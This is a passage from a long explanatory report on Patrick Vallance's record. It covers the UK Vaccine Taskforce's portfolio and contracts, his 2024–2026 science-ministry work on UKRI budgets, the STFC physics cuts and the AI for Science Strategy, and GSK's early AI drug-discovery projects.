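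She also objected when the NAO began an audit in the summer of 2020, before the unit had signed most of its contracts. In a letter to the head of the NAO, she called the investigation "poorly conceived" and said it had distracted her team. The audit did burden a small team, but by December the unit had committed billions of pounds under contracts with secret prices. The NAO's report was one of the few ways Parliament could learn what the government had agreed to.

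### Spreading the bets

In April 2020, about 190 possible vaccines were in development around the world. Officials dropped those that could not start human trials that year, which left about 50, and then cut the list to 23 based on the likely immune response and whether the company could deliver. They began detailed checks on 12. The NAO noted that officials never scored the candidates on a common scale, so it is hard to reconstruct why one was chosen over another. Officials replied that the data arrived at different times and ministers had to decide as they went.

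Bingham and Dix wanted the most promising vaccines of each of four types:

- **mRNA** vaccines carry instructions for making a piece of the virus.
- **Viral vector** vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a different, harmless virus.
- **Protein** vaccines contain a piece of the virus itself.
- **Whole virus** vaccines contain the entire virus after the makers have inactivated it.

The last two were well established but slower to develop. The other two were newer, and regulators had approved few or no products that used them.

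Buying several candidates made it more likely that at least one would work. Vaccine experts had told Bingham that a candidate already in human trials had about a 15% chance of working. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* gives a lower range of 5% to 10%, so 15% is only an illustration. If seven candidates each have a 15% chance, the probability that all of them fail is 0.85⁷, or about 32%, which leaves about a 68% chance that at least one works.

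That calculation assumes that the candidates would succeed or fail independently, but their chances were linked. No one had ever developed a successful vaccine against a human coronavirus, and if the immune system could not hold off this one for long, every candidate might have failed. Vaccines of the same type could also share a flaw. The table keeps each candidate's chance at 15% and changes only how the failures are linked.

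| How the seven candidates are linked | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 68% |
| Four independent types, with vaccines of the same type succeeding or failing together | 48% |
| A 50% chance that no vaccine can work; otherwise independent, with a 30% chance each | 46% |
| All succeed or fail together | 15% |

Buying vaccines of four types reduced the risk that they would all fail for the same reason. Seven vaccines of one type might have given the UK little more protection than a single vaccine. But buying different types could not help if no vaccine could work. In June 2020 the business department put the chance of developing a vaccine, receiving it on schedule and getting it to the public at between 26% and 77%.

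By mid-November the unit had at least outline agreements for seven vaccines. The orders below come from the NAO's December 2020 list, and the outcomes from the government's review.

| Vaccine | Type | Doses in first order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 100 million | In use from January 2021; about half donated abroad |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | 40 million | In use from December 2020; total order later 189 million |
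| Moderna | mRNA | 7 million | In use from April 2021; total order later 77 million |
| Novavax | Protein | 60 million | Approval in February 2022; order cut to 1–16 million |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 30 million | Order cut to 20 million, all donated |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | 60 million | Order cut to 7.5 million; approval in December 2022 |
| Valneva | Whole virus | 60 million | Contract cancelled in September 2021; approval in April 2022 |

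The regulator eventually approved all seven. If each had had an independent 15% chance, that would happen about once in 600,000 attempts. The experts had probably been far too pessimistic, and the candidates' chances were probably closely linked, since once one vaccine had shown that the immune system could be trained against this virus, the others were more likely to work too. The unit chose well, but it was also lucky that the problem was easier than almost anyone had expected.

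### Paying before the results

By 8 December 2020 the government had signed five contracts for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. At two doses per person, that was enough for about twice the UK population. The two outline agreements, with Janssen and Sanofi-GSK, would bring the total to 357 million doses and £3.7 billion. The department had at first expected to pay up to £294 million for each vaccine, but the average for the seven vaccines was more than £500 million.

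Almost a third of the money in the five signed contracts, £914 million, was due before any regulator had approved a vaccine. Companies used it to run trials and start production. If the vaccine failed, only one contract promised a full refund, two allowed the government to recover part of the payment, and two allowed it to recover nothing. The government also agreed in four of the contracts to cover certain legal claims over side effects, with no upper limit.

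The government accepted these terms because the UK was a small customer. Its priority groups totalled about 30 million people, and it was competing with the United States, Japan and the European Union. Bingham responded by making the UK useful to the companies in other ways, especially by helping them run trials. The unit paid for a national register of trial volunteers, which had more than 540,000 people by August 2022. Four of the seven developers ran some of their safety and effectiveness studies in the UK.

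Later trials helped the government decide how to use the vaccines it had bought. The Taskforce spent £19.3 million on COV-BOOST, a trial that gave people one of seven vaccines as a third dose after two doses of Oxford-AstraZeneca or Pfizer. The results helped the government's vaccine advisers choose mRNA vaccines for the autumn 2021 booster campaign.

Spending on factories produced quick results where a building already existed. The unit put new equipment into an Oxford Biomedica plant, which made the active ingredient for more than 76 million doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine. It also reserved a site in North Wales where Wockhardt put more than 87 million doses into vials.

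### Results and credit

The regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the NHS gave the first injection on 8 December. According to the government's review, this was the first time any country had given an approved, fully tested Covid-19 vaccine outside a trial. The Post's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* reported that by the end of October 2021 the NHS in England had given more than 87 million doses, and 85% of adults had received two.

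Vaccinating people was a separate programme. The health department was responsible for it, and NHS England ran it, with Public Health England handling storage and transport. In September 2020 the NHS thought it might need up to 46,000 staff. The government also funded the two programmes separately, making £4.6 billion available to the Vaccine Taskforce and £3.7 billion for the rollout for the period to March 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022).

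Bingham insisted on the division. She complained that from May 2020 the Cabinet Office kept inviting her senior staff to meetings about the rollout, which she called an "unnecessary distraction" because the unit was not responsible for it. But Public Health England worried that the boards choosing the vaccines lacked people who had run vaccination programmes. The choice of vaccine affected the rollout. Pfizer's, for example, needed storage at −70°C, which made it much harder to take to care homes. The NHS and Public Health England had no regular senior representation on the unit's programme board until September.

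Vallance led the taskforce only for its first weeks, so it is wrong to credit him with delivering the vaccination programme. He still deserves a large share of the credit for the unit's existence, because he saw before most of government that vaccines needed a separate team. The Oxford-AstraZeneca agreement also dates from his period. But most of the decisions that people now praise, including the choice of a broad portfolio and the recruitment of the negotiating team, were made under Bingham.

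The Covid-19 Inquiry published Hallett's *Module 4 Report*, on vaccines and treatments, on 16 April 2026. In her accompanying *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett called the vaccines one of the success stories of the pandemic and praised "in particular the Vaccine Taskforce". She cited a study estimating that vaccination had saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 or older in England by March 2023, and more than 25,000 in Scotland.

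Those numbers measure the effect of the vaccines. Without the unit, the UK would still have obtained vaccines, perhaps through the EU's purchasing scheme, but probably later or in smaller quantities. The unit's own contribution was the time it gained, which saved lives in a winter when thousands of people were dying each week, though nobody can say exactly how many.

### Failed bets and the end of the unit

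A vaccine portfolio is supposed to include some purchases that turn out to be unnecessary, so an unused vaccine does not prove that ordering it was a mistake. For example, the government cancelled its order for 60 million doses of Valneva's vaccine in September 2021, when two other vaccines had already protected most adults. The regulator approved Valneva's vaccine seven months later. The purchase failed because the vaccine came too late to be useful to the UK. The government's review does not give the cost of the cancellation.

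The UK was slower than the United States and Canada to buy Moderna's vaccine. Jones had flagged it as urgent on 27 March 2020, and the other two countries signed deals in August, but the UK did not sign until November, and then for only 7 million doses. The Pfizer and Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccines made up for the delay, but the UK would have badly needed Moderna's if either had failed.

The clearest disappointment was the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire. The government had allocated £65 million for it in 2018, and it was meant to be able to make one to three million doses within three months in an emergency, according to evidence at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). It was still under construction when the pandemic began. In May 2020 the government added £93 million to expand it and open it a year early, in summer 2021. By August the full opening had slipped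 to early 2022, only two or three months ahead of the original schedule. The government added another £48 million in March 2021, and in April 2022 the centre's board sold it to Catalent, an American manufacturer.

A new factory in Braintree, Essex, cost the unit £127 million and also made no Covid-19 vaccine. It now works on cell and gene therapies. The spare factories can be defended as insurance, because in 2020 nobody knew that Oxford Biomedica and plants abroad would be enough. This defence is weaker for the Oxfordshire centre, which was also meant to be ready for the next pandemic. Since the sale, its availability in an emergency depends on a private owner.

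Vaccines also could not protect everyone. Officials had given treatments to a separate taskforce, which Vallance also helped to set up, so that the vaccine team could focus on vaccines. Lawyers for a group of clinically vulnerable families told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the treatment programme was slower and more bureaucratic, and that it left behind people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. The Vaccine Taskforce itself had remained responsible for preventive antibodies for about 500,000 such people, but the government never bought them. Treatment research did have one major success. A UK trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, was effective, and the drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK by March 2021.

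Bingham left in December 2020, and Dix led the unit until June 2021. The business and health departments ran it jointly from that August until it closed in autumn 2022. The new UK Health Security Agency then took over buying vaccines, and the Office for Life Sciences, a joint team of two departments, took over the work on factories.

There was a reasonable case for closing the taskforce, since buying boosters had become routine and temporary staff had jobs to go back to. But Bingham had blamed the lack of preparation before 2020 on a civil service that was suspicious of industry and had few contacts there. The specialists who fixed this took many of their contacts with them when they left. Hallett warned in 2026 that the country must not allow its capability "to wither", and she recommended a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations for developing, buying and making vaccines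 and treatments. Her recommendation suggests she did not think the permanent bodies had fully replaced the unit's expertise.

### Why it worked

The people who ran the unit and those who reviewed it largely agree on the conditions for its success:

- **A goal with a deadline.** DSIT emphasises that everyone could tell whether the unit had achieved its main aim.
- **Specialists inside the team.** Reviewers from the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which checks major government projects, attributed the unit's success to "expertise and agility". Its industry experts worked alongside officials who knew how to get a decision through Whitehall.
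- **A full-time leader with the Prime Minister's support.** Ministers kept the final say over spending.
- **Quick approvals.** The NAO describes higher spending limits, shorter reviews and a single meeting of the ministers concerned.
- **Willingness to lose money.** Hallett and DSIT both stress that the government paid for vaccines knowing that some might fail.
- **Something to offer companies.** Help with trials and factories made a fairly small customer more attractive.
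- **Science that already existed.** Hallett points to decades of earlier research on vaccines, including mRNA, and to the UK's strength in clinical trials. The government's review adds that companies had a huge commercial incentive to succeed.

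## Science minister from 2024 to 2026: money, research and growth

As science minister, Vallance dealt with far more money than the Vaccine Taskforce had, but he was less directly involved in deciding how to spend it. A science minister argues for a budget and sets broad priorities for the agencies that receive it. Scientists then mostly choose the projects, under a rule that British governments call the Haldane principle, after the politician Richard Haldane.

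### From the Treasury to a grant

The Treasury set the research budget for April 2026 to March 2030 in its June 2025 Spending Review. DSIT divided its share among agencies that October, and UKRI published its own breakdown in December. The table shows how the money was divided, down to the grants that physicists and astronomers apply for. Their research council is the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), one of seven within UKRI.

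| Budget | Who sets it | Total for the four years |
|---|---|---|
| All public research and development | Treasury | £86 billion |
| DSIT's research budget | Treasury | £58.5 billion |
| UKRI | DSIT | £38.6 billion |
| UKRI's curiosity-driven research | UKRI, within DSIT's priorities | £14.5 billion |
| Grants for projects that researchers propose | UKRI | £3.3 billion |
| STFC's share of those grants | UKRI | £344 million |

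At the lowest level of the funding system, the councils invite applications and choose between them with advice from experts in the field. A minister can make one budget larger than another but should not decide which applications get funded.

The largest item outside UKRI in DSIT's (2025) plans was £8.7 billion for EU programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk projects, was to get £1.2 billion. AISI was to get £60 million a year, down from £66 million in 2025–26.

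Vallance resigned less than four months after the new budgets took effect. We can judge how he and UKRI organised the funding, but it is much too early to assess the research it supported.

### What £86 billion is worth

Vallance told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 3 March 2026 that this was "the biggest ever settlement for R&D". That is true in cash terms. Annual spending rises from £20.4 billion in 2025–26 to £22.6 billion in 2029–30, or about 2.6% a year. The real increase over the whole period would be a little over 2% if prices rise by 2% a year, and zero if they rise by 2.6%.

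*R&D in the 2025 Spending Review* (2025), by the research funding campaign group CaSE, described the settlement as broadly flat after inflation. CaSE had wanted more, but thought this was perhaps the best researchers could have hoped for when the Treasury was cutting other budgets. Smith's *Spending Review 2025*, for Wellcome, was more critical. It pointed out that the previous government had first planned to spend £22 billion a year by 2024–25, and that the new plans would not reach that level until 2029.

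DSIT and the Ministry of Defence did better than other departments, most of which got the same cash for research each year, a cut in real terms. Research spending within the overseas aid budget was to halve, from £800 million to £400 million a year. It is hard to know how much of DSIT's success was Vallance's doing, because the Chancellor made the decision and Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State, spoke for the department in Cabinet.

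The settlement began to shrink before Vallance left. Governments count research as capital spending, and in June 2026 the Defence Investment Plan took 1% from every department's capital budget over four years. In October the new Chancellor, John Healey, took a further 1% from 2027–28 onwards. *The Budget* (Coe, 2026) estimated that the two cuts together would cost DBIST about £1 billion.

DBIST had not yet decided where the cuts would fall, but research had little room to absorb them. DSIT's annual research budget was due to grow from £13.9 billion to £15.2 billion, a rise of only about 1% in real terms if inflation is 2% a year. If research took a full share of the cuts, its budget would be smaller in real terms at the end of the period than at the start.

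### The three pots

UKRI used to divide most of its money between nine bodies: the seven research councils, a funder of English universities and Innovate UK, which supports companies. Since April 2026 it has divided the money by purpose instead. Ministers chose three purposes, and UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, set a budget for each, which officials call a "bucket". A fourth bucket pays for things the other three share, such as equipment and training.

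| Pot | 2026–27 | 2029–30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | £3.65 billion | £3.64 billion | −0.4% |
| Government and social priorities | £1.92 billion | £2.18 billion | +13% |
| Support for innovative companies | £1.64 billion | £1.95 billion | +19% |
| Shared infrastructure and skills | £2.00 billion | £2.23 billion | +11% |

These amounts come from UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. Work in the second and third pots mostly follows the government's industrial strategy, and UKRI wants it to attract an average of £3 of private money for every £1 of public money. AI gets £1.6 billion from those two pots over the four years. In the priorities pot, AI's annual budget almost triples, from £143 million to £397 million, while the life sciences budget falls from £286 million to £234 million.

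Vallance gave the Lords committee two main reasons for the change. Few people in government had paid attention to nine bodies with modest budgets, but UKRI's total was large enough that ministers and officials kept asking where the money went. He also wanted to protect basic research, because a clearly labelled budget is harder to take money from unnoticed. He had seen companies make the mistake of thinking they could stop long-term work for a while without consequences.

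He added that the old divisions made it hard to fund work across disciplines, citing AI, which fits no single council but will change research in all of them.

The label also makes it easier to see how much the government is not spending, which his critics soon noticed. When asked whether the policy was to cut curiosity-driven research in favour of the other pots, Vallance said it was "the exact opposite" and that funding for projects proposed by researchers would rise from £737 million a year to £866 million. A UKRI (2026) diagram that maps the old budgets to the new pots supports his starting figure, showing £737 million for 2025–26.

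But those grants make up less than a quarter of the curiosity-driven pot. About 61% of it, or £8.9 billion, is the block grant that English universities receive based on the quality of their research. Vallance said the money was in that pot "because you had to put it somewhere". It is odd to call the grant curiosity-driven, since universities can spend it as they like.

The whole pot also stays flat in cash terms, so annual inflation of 2% would reduce its real value by about 6% between 2026–27 and 2029–30. Its share of the three main pots falls from 51% to 47%. Part of that fall is an accounting change, because UKRI is moving some university funds into other pots from 2027–28.

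The growth in grants must also be set against a cut elsewhere. UKRI is phasing out some special university funds, worth about 3% of the block grant or roughly £66 million a year, and says that more grants will make up for them. But grants are due to rise by only £51 million between 2026–27 and 2029–30, so the increase after the first year may not leave universities any better off.

CaSE's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025) said that nobody could compare the new budgets with earlier ones, so it was unclear whether basic research was losing money or just changing category. Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State, asked UKRI to explain how the old budgets fitted the new ones, and the diagram followed in March. UKRI had presented the reform as a way to make spending more transparent, but from December until March researchers knew less about spending than they had before the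 reform.

Lord Stern, an economist on the committee, objected that the most interesting research moves back and forth between pure and applied work, so rigid pots could be as harmful as rigid disciplines. Vallance accepted the risk and expected UKRI to move money between the pots when necessary. That flexibility is sensible, but it weakens the protection he wanted for basic research, because UKRI could also take money out of that pot.

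### The dispute over physics

Physicists had the strongest reason to doubt that basic research was safe. STFC funds research in particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics, but it also runs large national laboratories and pays the UK's subscriptions to international projects such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The subscriptions are fixed in advance, often in foreign currency, and the laboratories use a lot of electricity. When these costs rise and the total budget does not, research grants are one of the few things STFC can cut.

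UKRI gave STFC an almost flat budget, rising from £835 million to £842 million over the four years. STFC's costs were due to rise by £162 million, according to CaSE's *An update on UKRI's funding changes*. STFC had already cut funding for new grants by 15% in 2025, as Physics Today's *UK physical scientists brace for new round of funding cuts* reported. UKRI had also withdrawn money for an upgrade to LHCb, one of the main experiments at CERN, and for a new collider in the United States.

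On 28 January 2026 STFC's head, Michele Dougherty, wrote to the physicists about a *reprioritisation of PPAN investments* (2026). PPAN is the official abbreviation for the three fields. According to the website *UK Particle Physics* (2026), which collects documents on the dispute, the letter announced a cut of about 30%. STFC asked each project to explain by 10 March what it would lose if its funding fell by 20%, 40% or 60%, and at what point it could not continue.

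Many physicists took this as a warning that the cuts were coming. In an open letter, the STFC Advisory Panels (2026), through which researchers advise the council, called a reduction of 30% "a fundamental structural change". The heads of university physics departments wrote to Vallance to express their "deep concern". Other councils had paused some grants at about the same time, which worried scientists in other fields too. The Lords committee received letters from the Royal Society and several other learned bodies.

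Vallance told the committee that the pauses were short breaks while councils changed their application systems, and that STFC's trouble was a separate, long-standing problem. He said that spending on international projects had grown by about 20% over six or seven years, compared with 11% for domestic spending, and that other councils had been covering STFC's overspending. He called the physicists' concern legitimate and UKRI's communication "terrible".

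Vallance was less convincing when he told the committee that there had been "no statement about a 30% reduction", only a request to work out what such reductions would mean. UKRI had not made a final decision, but STFC had told physicists the size of the cut it was planning for, and researchers with staff on short contracts could not reasonably treat that as hypothetical.

Vallance also denied that there had ever been a "hard partition" between facilities and research grants within STFC. Lord Drayson, a former science minister who sat on the committee, recalled that his government had introduced protections after the financial crisis of 2007–08 to stop rising facility costs from hitting other budgets. Both accounts could be right if the protections were never absolute.

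When asked who would decide on any cuts, Vallance cited the Haldane principle and said the research councils would, with expert advice. That is a good answer for decisions such as which telescope to close, but it does not explain why STFC's budget was flat when UKRI's annual budget was due to grow by about £1.2 billion between 2025–26 and 2029–30. DSIT and UKRI set those totals, and ministers are entitled to ask about them.

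### What changed by July 2026

STFC announced the outcome on 9 July, eleven days before Vallance resigned. The physics and astronomy budget would fall by 2.7% by 2029–30, instead of 30%. STFC also promised to keep the numbers of postdoctoral researchers and PhD students at 2025–26 levels. University groups had already identified more than 200 research jobs at risk, according to the Institute of Physics (IOP).

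The savings then had to come from the laboratories. Rathbone (2026), in *Significant cuts following STFC prioritisation*, reported a 15% cut for three large facilities that serve many sciences: the ISIS neutron source, the Central Laser Facility and Diamond Light Source, which uses very bright X-rays to study materials and molecules. STFC would pay its international subscriptions in full, including a 19% rise. UKRI added about £135 million over three years to soften the change, according to Times Higher Education's *Hundreds of science jobs cut as STFC unveils austerity plan*. If STFC is still off track at reviews in 2027 and 2028, it may have to close one of the facilities.

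The physicists' campaign worked, at least in part. Banks, in *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts*, attributes the smaller cut to lobbying. Vallance had told the committee in March that basic research in physics "needs to be protected". The smaller cut is consistent with that, but there is no public record of what he did to bring it about.

The 2.7% figure also understates the cut. It is in cash terms, so with inflation at 2% the budget would lose about 10% of its value. It is also measured from 2025–26, after the earlier reduction in grants. PPAP (2026), the advisory panel for particle physics, called that year a "historical low" and estimated that funding for the three fields would be about 20% lower in real terms than in 2021. Keeping the researchers' jobs also left less money for their experiments, and the panel expected a 10% cut to projects.

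The UK will therefore withdraw from the LHCb upgrade, in which it was the largest partner, and from a telescope in Hawaii. In 2028, STFC will stop paying for e-MERLIN, a network of seven radio telescopes run from Jodrell Bank. A week after Vallance resigned, Times Higher Education's *Jodrell Bank loses funding as STFC details physics cuts* (2026) reported that the observatory had warned it might have to close after losing £2.8 million of support.

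These sums are small next to UKRI's budget. The cut to the three shared facilities saves £28 million a year, about 0.3% of what UKRI will spend in 2029–30. Rathbone wrote that nobody had yet given a satisfactory reason for keeping STFC's budget flat. UKRI's *STFC prioritisation outcomes* (2026) explains why the council's costs rose, but not why its budget stayed flat. Ministers and UKRI probably preferred to spend the growth on the other pots. That choice is defensible, but they should have argued for it openly.

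The argument over the physics cuts continued after Vallance left. Times Higher Education's *Burnham ally urges chancellor to reverse physics cuts* (2026) reported that the Liverpool mayor Steve Rotheram and the physicist Brian Cox were among those who expressed concern before the October Budget. Healey did not step in. In November the trade union Prospect told Chapman it had "lost confidence" in him, partly over the STFC cuts, according to Salmon's *Trade union has "lost confidence" in UKRI chief executive* (2026).

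### AI for science

Vallance's main AI policy as minister concerned the use of AI in research. DSIT's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) appeared on 20 November 2025 with a foreword by Vallance and Kanishka Narayan, who now leads the AI Taskforce. It has 15 actions and a budget of up to £137 million, or about £34 million a year. This is small next to the £1.6 billion that UKRI plans to spend on AI over the same period. Much of the strategy therefore depends on other organisations' budgets.

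The strategy concentrates on five fields in which the UK is already strong: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. Its first "mission" is to develop "trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030". DSIT planned to use AI at several stages of the work that comes before human trials:

1. **Finding a target.** AI systems search the scientific literature and genetic data for a protein or process in the body that a drug could affect.
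2. **Finding a molecule.** Other models predict how tightly a molecule will bind to the target. They need examples to learn from, and DSIT put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium that is measuring how drugs and proteins interact.
3. **Predicting how the drug behaves.** Models estimate how the body will absorb and break down the molecule and whether it will be toxic, so that chemists can improve it before testing.
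4. **Convincing the regulator.** The medicines regulator must learn to assess evidence from these models and from simulated trials.

The 100-day target is vague because the strategy does not specify when the 100 days begin or how many drugs must meet the deadline. A team that starts with a well-understood drug target has a far easier task than one that starts with a poorly understood disease. The 100-day target also does not cover human trials, where many candidates fail. If AI mainly produces candidates faster, companies could end up with more of them waiting for trials. Reducing the failure rate would be a larger gain, but the mission sets no target for that.

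#### Automated laboratories

An AI model can suggest thousands of experiments, but someone still has to do them. In an automated laboratory, robots carry them out, and software analyses the results and chooses what to try next. DSIT calls this a "closed loop" because no person has to step in between experiments. The strategy's example is a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that did 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst. The Liverpool team published that work in 2020, so the method was not new when the strategy appeared.

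DSIT wanted more automated laboratories and promised an open competition for teams that could build or expand them. The Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies and research, would run the competition. The laboratories would also produce data in a consistent format, which is a large part of their value to the rest of the strategy.

#### Data and computing

DSIT based its approach to data on the history of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that scientists began in 1971. By 2020 it held 172,816 structures, all found by experiment and recorded in a standard form. DSIT argues that other sciences have no AlphaFold because they have no equivalent collection. This is persuasive but may be incomplete, since some fields may also be harder to predict, even with good data.

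The strategy favours making new data over cleaning up old records. UKRI is to store all useful data from experiments at its own facilities by 2030, in a form that others can find and reuse. It will also test ways to collect results that scientists rarely publish, especially failed experiments, because a model trained only on successes will tend to overestimate how well new ideas will work.

Researchers get computing time through the AI Research Resource, a national service that includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The strategy sets out three sizes of award, measured in hours on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI:

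| Award | Processor hours | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Small projects and first-time users | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Large research projects | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months |
| "System takeover" for a mission | Up to 1.4 million | 2 weeks |

The largest award is equivalent to running about 4,200 processors, roughly 80% of the system's capacity, day and night for a fortnight. Few university groups could afford to buy that much computing time commercially. UKRI can offer the award only occasionally because all other users must share the remaining fifth while it runs.

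OpenBind does its measurements at Diamond Light Source, and the strategy promised to improve the facility's equipment for producing data suited to AI. Eight months later, the physics cuts threatened Diamond and other facilities with a 15% reduction. Rathbone warned that such cuts could undermine the government's priorities in AI and quantum computing. Grants for AI research that relies on Diamond's data will not help much if the facility has fewer staff or runs for fewer hours.

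#### What the strategy had delivered

By July 2026 the government could point to more computing power and several new funds, but the strategy was too recent to have produced a drug. Some of its best examples were older than the strategy. Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, and a team at Cambridge had already used it to develop a model of how materials behave. The UK government's *UK to become world leader in drug discovery* announced OpenBind in June 2025.

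National AI computing capacity grew from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025, according to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The 2025 capacity was only 5% of the government's 2030 target of 420 exaflops.

The government announced some of the money twice, which makes it harder to follow. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* included the £137 million in a new AI plan for UKRI, but according to its notes, this was the same money announced in November. The announcement also listed £36 million to upgrade Dawn. Separately, the UK government's *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* reported that, a month after its launch, the government's Sovereign AI venture fund invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. The investment supports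 the same goal but did not result from the science strategy.

By its own count, the government had also met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions in its wider AI plan by January 2026, according to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Many of these actions consist of setting up a body or starting a programme, which the government can do well before anyone knows whether it is useful.

### Growth, regulation and drug prices

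Vallance believed that the UK was good at starting technology companies but less good at helping them grow. He told the Lords committee that an early government contract was often worth more to a company than a grant, because it attracted private investors. He was working with the Treasury to change public purchasing, and Innovate UK was beginning to give larger sums to fewer companies.

He also wanted government to tolerate more failure. If it backed five companies and three collapsed, he said, that was "the price of success for innovation". He said the National Audit Office and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, were sympathetic. The Vaccine Taskforce's portfolio was based on the same reasoning, but it is harder to apply to companies because there may be no clear test of which ones succeeded and no date by which the results will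 be known. Kendall pointed out that ministers would have to defend the failures in the Commons.

The committee had asked for a new council of ministers to coordinate this work, and the government replied that an existing Cabinet committee on technology could do it. When Lord Berkeley asked how often the Cabinet committee met and what it had produced, Kendall talked about the importance of leadership and investment but did not answer either question.

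In October 2024 the government made a more concrete attempt to help new products reach the market by setting up the Regulatory Innovation Office. The office does not regulate anything itself, but is meant to speed up regulators' decisions on new technologies. In March 2026 Vallance said it was working across government to find regulatory barriers, but he did not name any it had removed. Under the AI for Science Strategy, the office was also meant to help the medicines regulator prepare for evidence from AI models, which could matter a lot if drug companies start to rely on those models.

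The same models could replace some animal tests. In 2025 three departments, including DSIT, published a strategy to develop alternatives and get regulators to accept them. The government committed £30 million to a research hub, which is to develop models both in vitro, such as cells grown in a laboratory, and in vivo, meaning in living animals. The plan is therefore to reduce animal testing gradually, at a pace that depends on proving that each new method predicts harm to people at least as well as the test it replaces.

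Several drug companies cancelled or delayed investments in the UK in 2025, arguing that the NHS paid too little for new medicines and was slow to use them. Vallance told the committee that AstraZeneca liked the UK for research but was "extremely worried" that patients there were not getting its medicines. The government then made a deal with the United States under which the NHS pays more for new drugs. Vallance thought the deal would help keep companies in the country and get the best treatments to patients sooner.

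He supported this by listing investments of £1 billion each from BioNTech and Moderna and £500 million each from UCB and Convatec. These are mostly promises to spend over several years, and Moderna made its agreement with the previous government in 2022. The list shows that companies still saw reasons to come to the UK, but not that the deal persuaded them. The cost to the NHS is more certain than the benefit, because higher prices apply to every patient who gets a drug, while a company can revise its investment plans at any time.

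### The Oxford to Cambridge corridor

Vallance took on the growth corridor in January 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance quits as science minister* (2026), and it is the only part of his ministerial work he kept after resigning. The aim is to turn the area between the two universities into a single, larger economy for science and technology. Researchers and companies there need laboratories, but also housing and transport, which no science minister controls. His job was largely to persuade other departments, local councils and investors to follow the same plan.

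By 2026, the property company Prologis had promised more than £3 billion for life science parks, including in Cambridge. Culham, near Oxford, had become the first of the government's AI Growth Zones, which are meant to attract data centres. It is also to host powerful computers for research on fusion energy. Buildings on this scale take years to finish, and it will take longer to learn whether they created new activity or drew it from other parts of the country.

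The corridor may also have to compete harder for research money. Coe reported in October that Burnham's government wants UKRI to concentrate £1 billion on "priority clusters across the country". The government had not yet said which places would qualify.

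## What Vallance has said about AI: regulation, copyright, jobs and risk

Vallance set out his own views on AI policy at length in the spring of 2023. He published a review of digital regulation in March, as Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and answered MPs' questions in May, a few weeks after leaving that job. From July 2024 he spoke as a minister and was bound to defend government policy, so his statements from then on are a poorer guide to his own views. His dealings with AI began earlier, in his last year at GSK.

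### Two projects at GSK

In July 2017 GSK hired Exscientia, a company that grew out of the University of Dundee, to design drug molecules with AI. Chemists usually improve a promising molecule by making and testing many variants of it. Exscientia's software chose which variants to make, then learned from the test results and proposed the next batch. It had to balance several properties, such as how strongly a molecule acts on its target and how the body absorbs and breaks it down.

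GSK would name up to ten targets and pay up to £33 million if all ten projects succeeded, according to the University of Dundee's *Exscientia enters strategic drug discovery collaboration with GSK* (2017). That is an average of £3.3 million per project, on top of payments for the research. The contract also rewarded Exscientia for making fewer compounds. Its chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, said that on earlier projects the method had taken about a quarter of the usual time and a quarter of the usual cost. He was describing his own product, so GSK was sensible to tie much of the money to results.

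Three months later GSK helped launch ATOM, a consortium with two American national laboratories and the University of California, San Francisco. It aimed to cut the time between choosing a target and having a molecule ready for human trials from six years to one (Kurtzman, 2017, *Public-Private Consortium Aims to Cut Preclinical Cancer Drug Discovery from Six Years*). Supercomputers would predict the safety and effectiveness of many molecules at once, so chemists would not have to work through them one by one.

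GSK gave ATOM data on more than two million compounds and on 500 molecules that had failed in development. Drug companies usually keep data on such failures private. Eight years later, the AI for Science Strategy, which Vallance introduced as minister, also aimed to collect the results of failed experiments.

Exscientia did deliver a molecule to GSK for the lung disease COPD, according to pharmaphorum's *GSK adds to COPD pipeline as Exscientia deal bears fruit*. It was the first of a possible ten and still had to go through human trials. Exscientia later struggled. Bayer ended a €240 million partnership with the company in 2022, and Exscientia eventually merged into a rival, Recursion, after a difficult year described in Fierce Biotech's *After a tough year, Exscientia folds into Recursion to create an AI*.

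John Baldoni, a senior vice-president, spoke for GSK in both announcements. Vallance was responsible for the projects as head of research. They show that GSK tried AI early under him but reveal little about what he thought of it.

### The 2023 review of digital regulation

In November 2022, Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor, announced a review of how the UK regulates new technologies and asked Vallance to lead it. In a letter to Hunt the following February, published in the *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (Vallance, 2023), Vallance described his task as finding regulation that would attract investment and help British businesses grow. The entrepreneurs Priya Lakhani and Matt Clifford helped him with the report on digital technologies, which came out in March.

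Hunt had asked how rules could help growth, so Vallance's answer does not fully show how he would weigh growth against safety. Critics and supporters still have reason to read it as a sign of his instincts.

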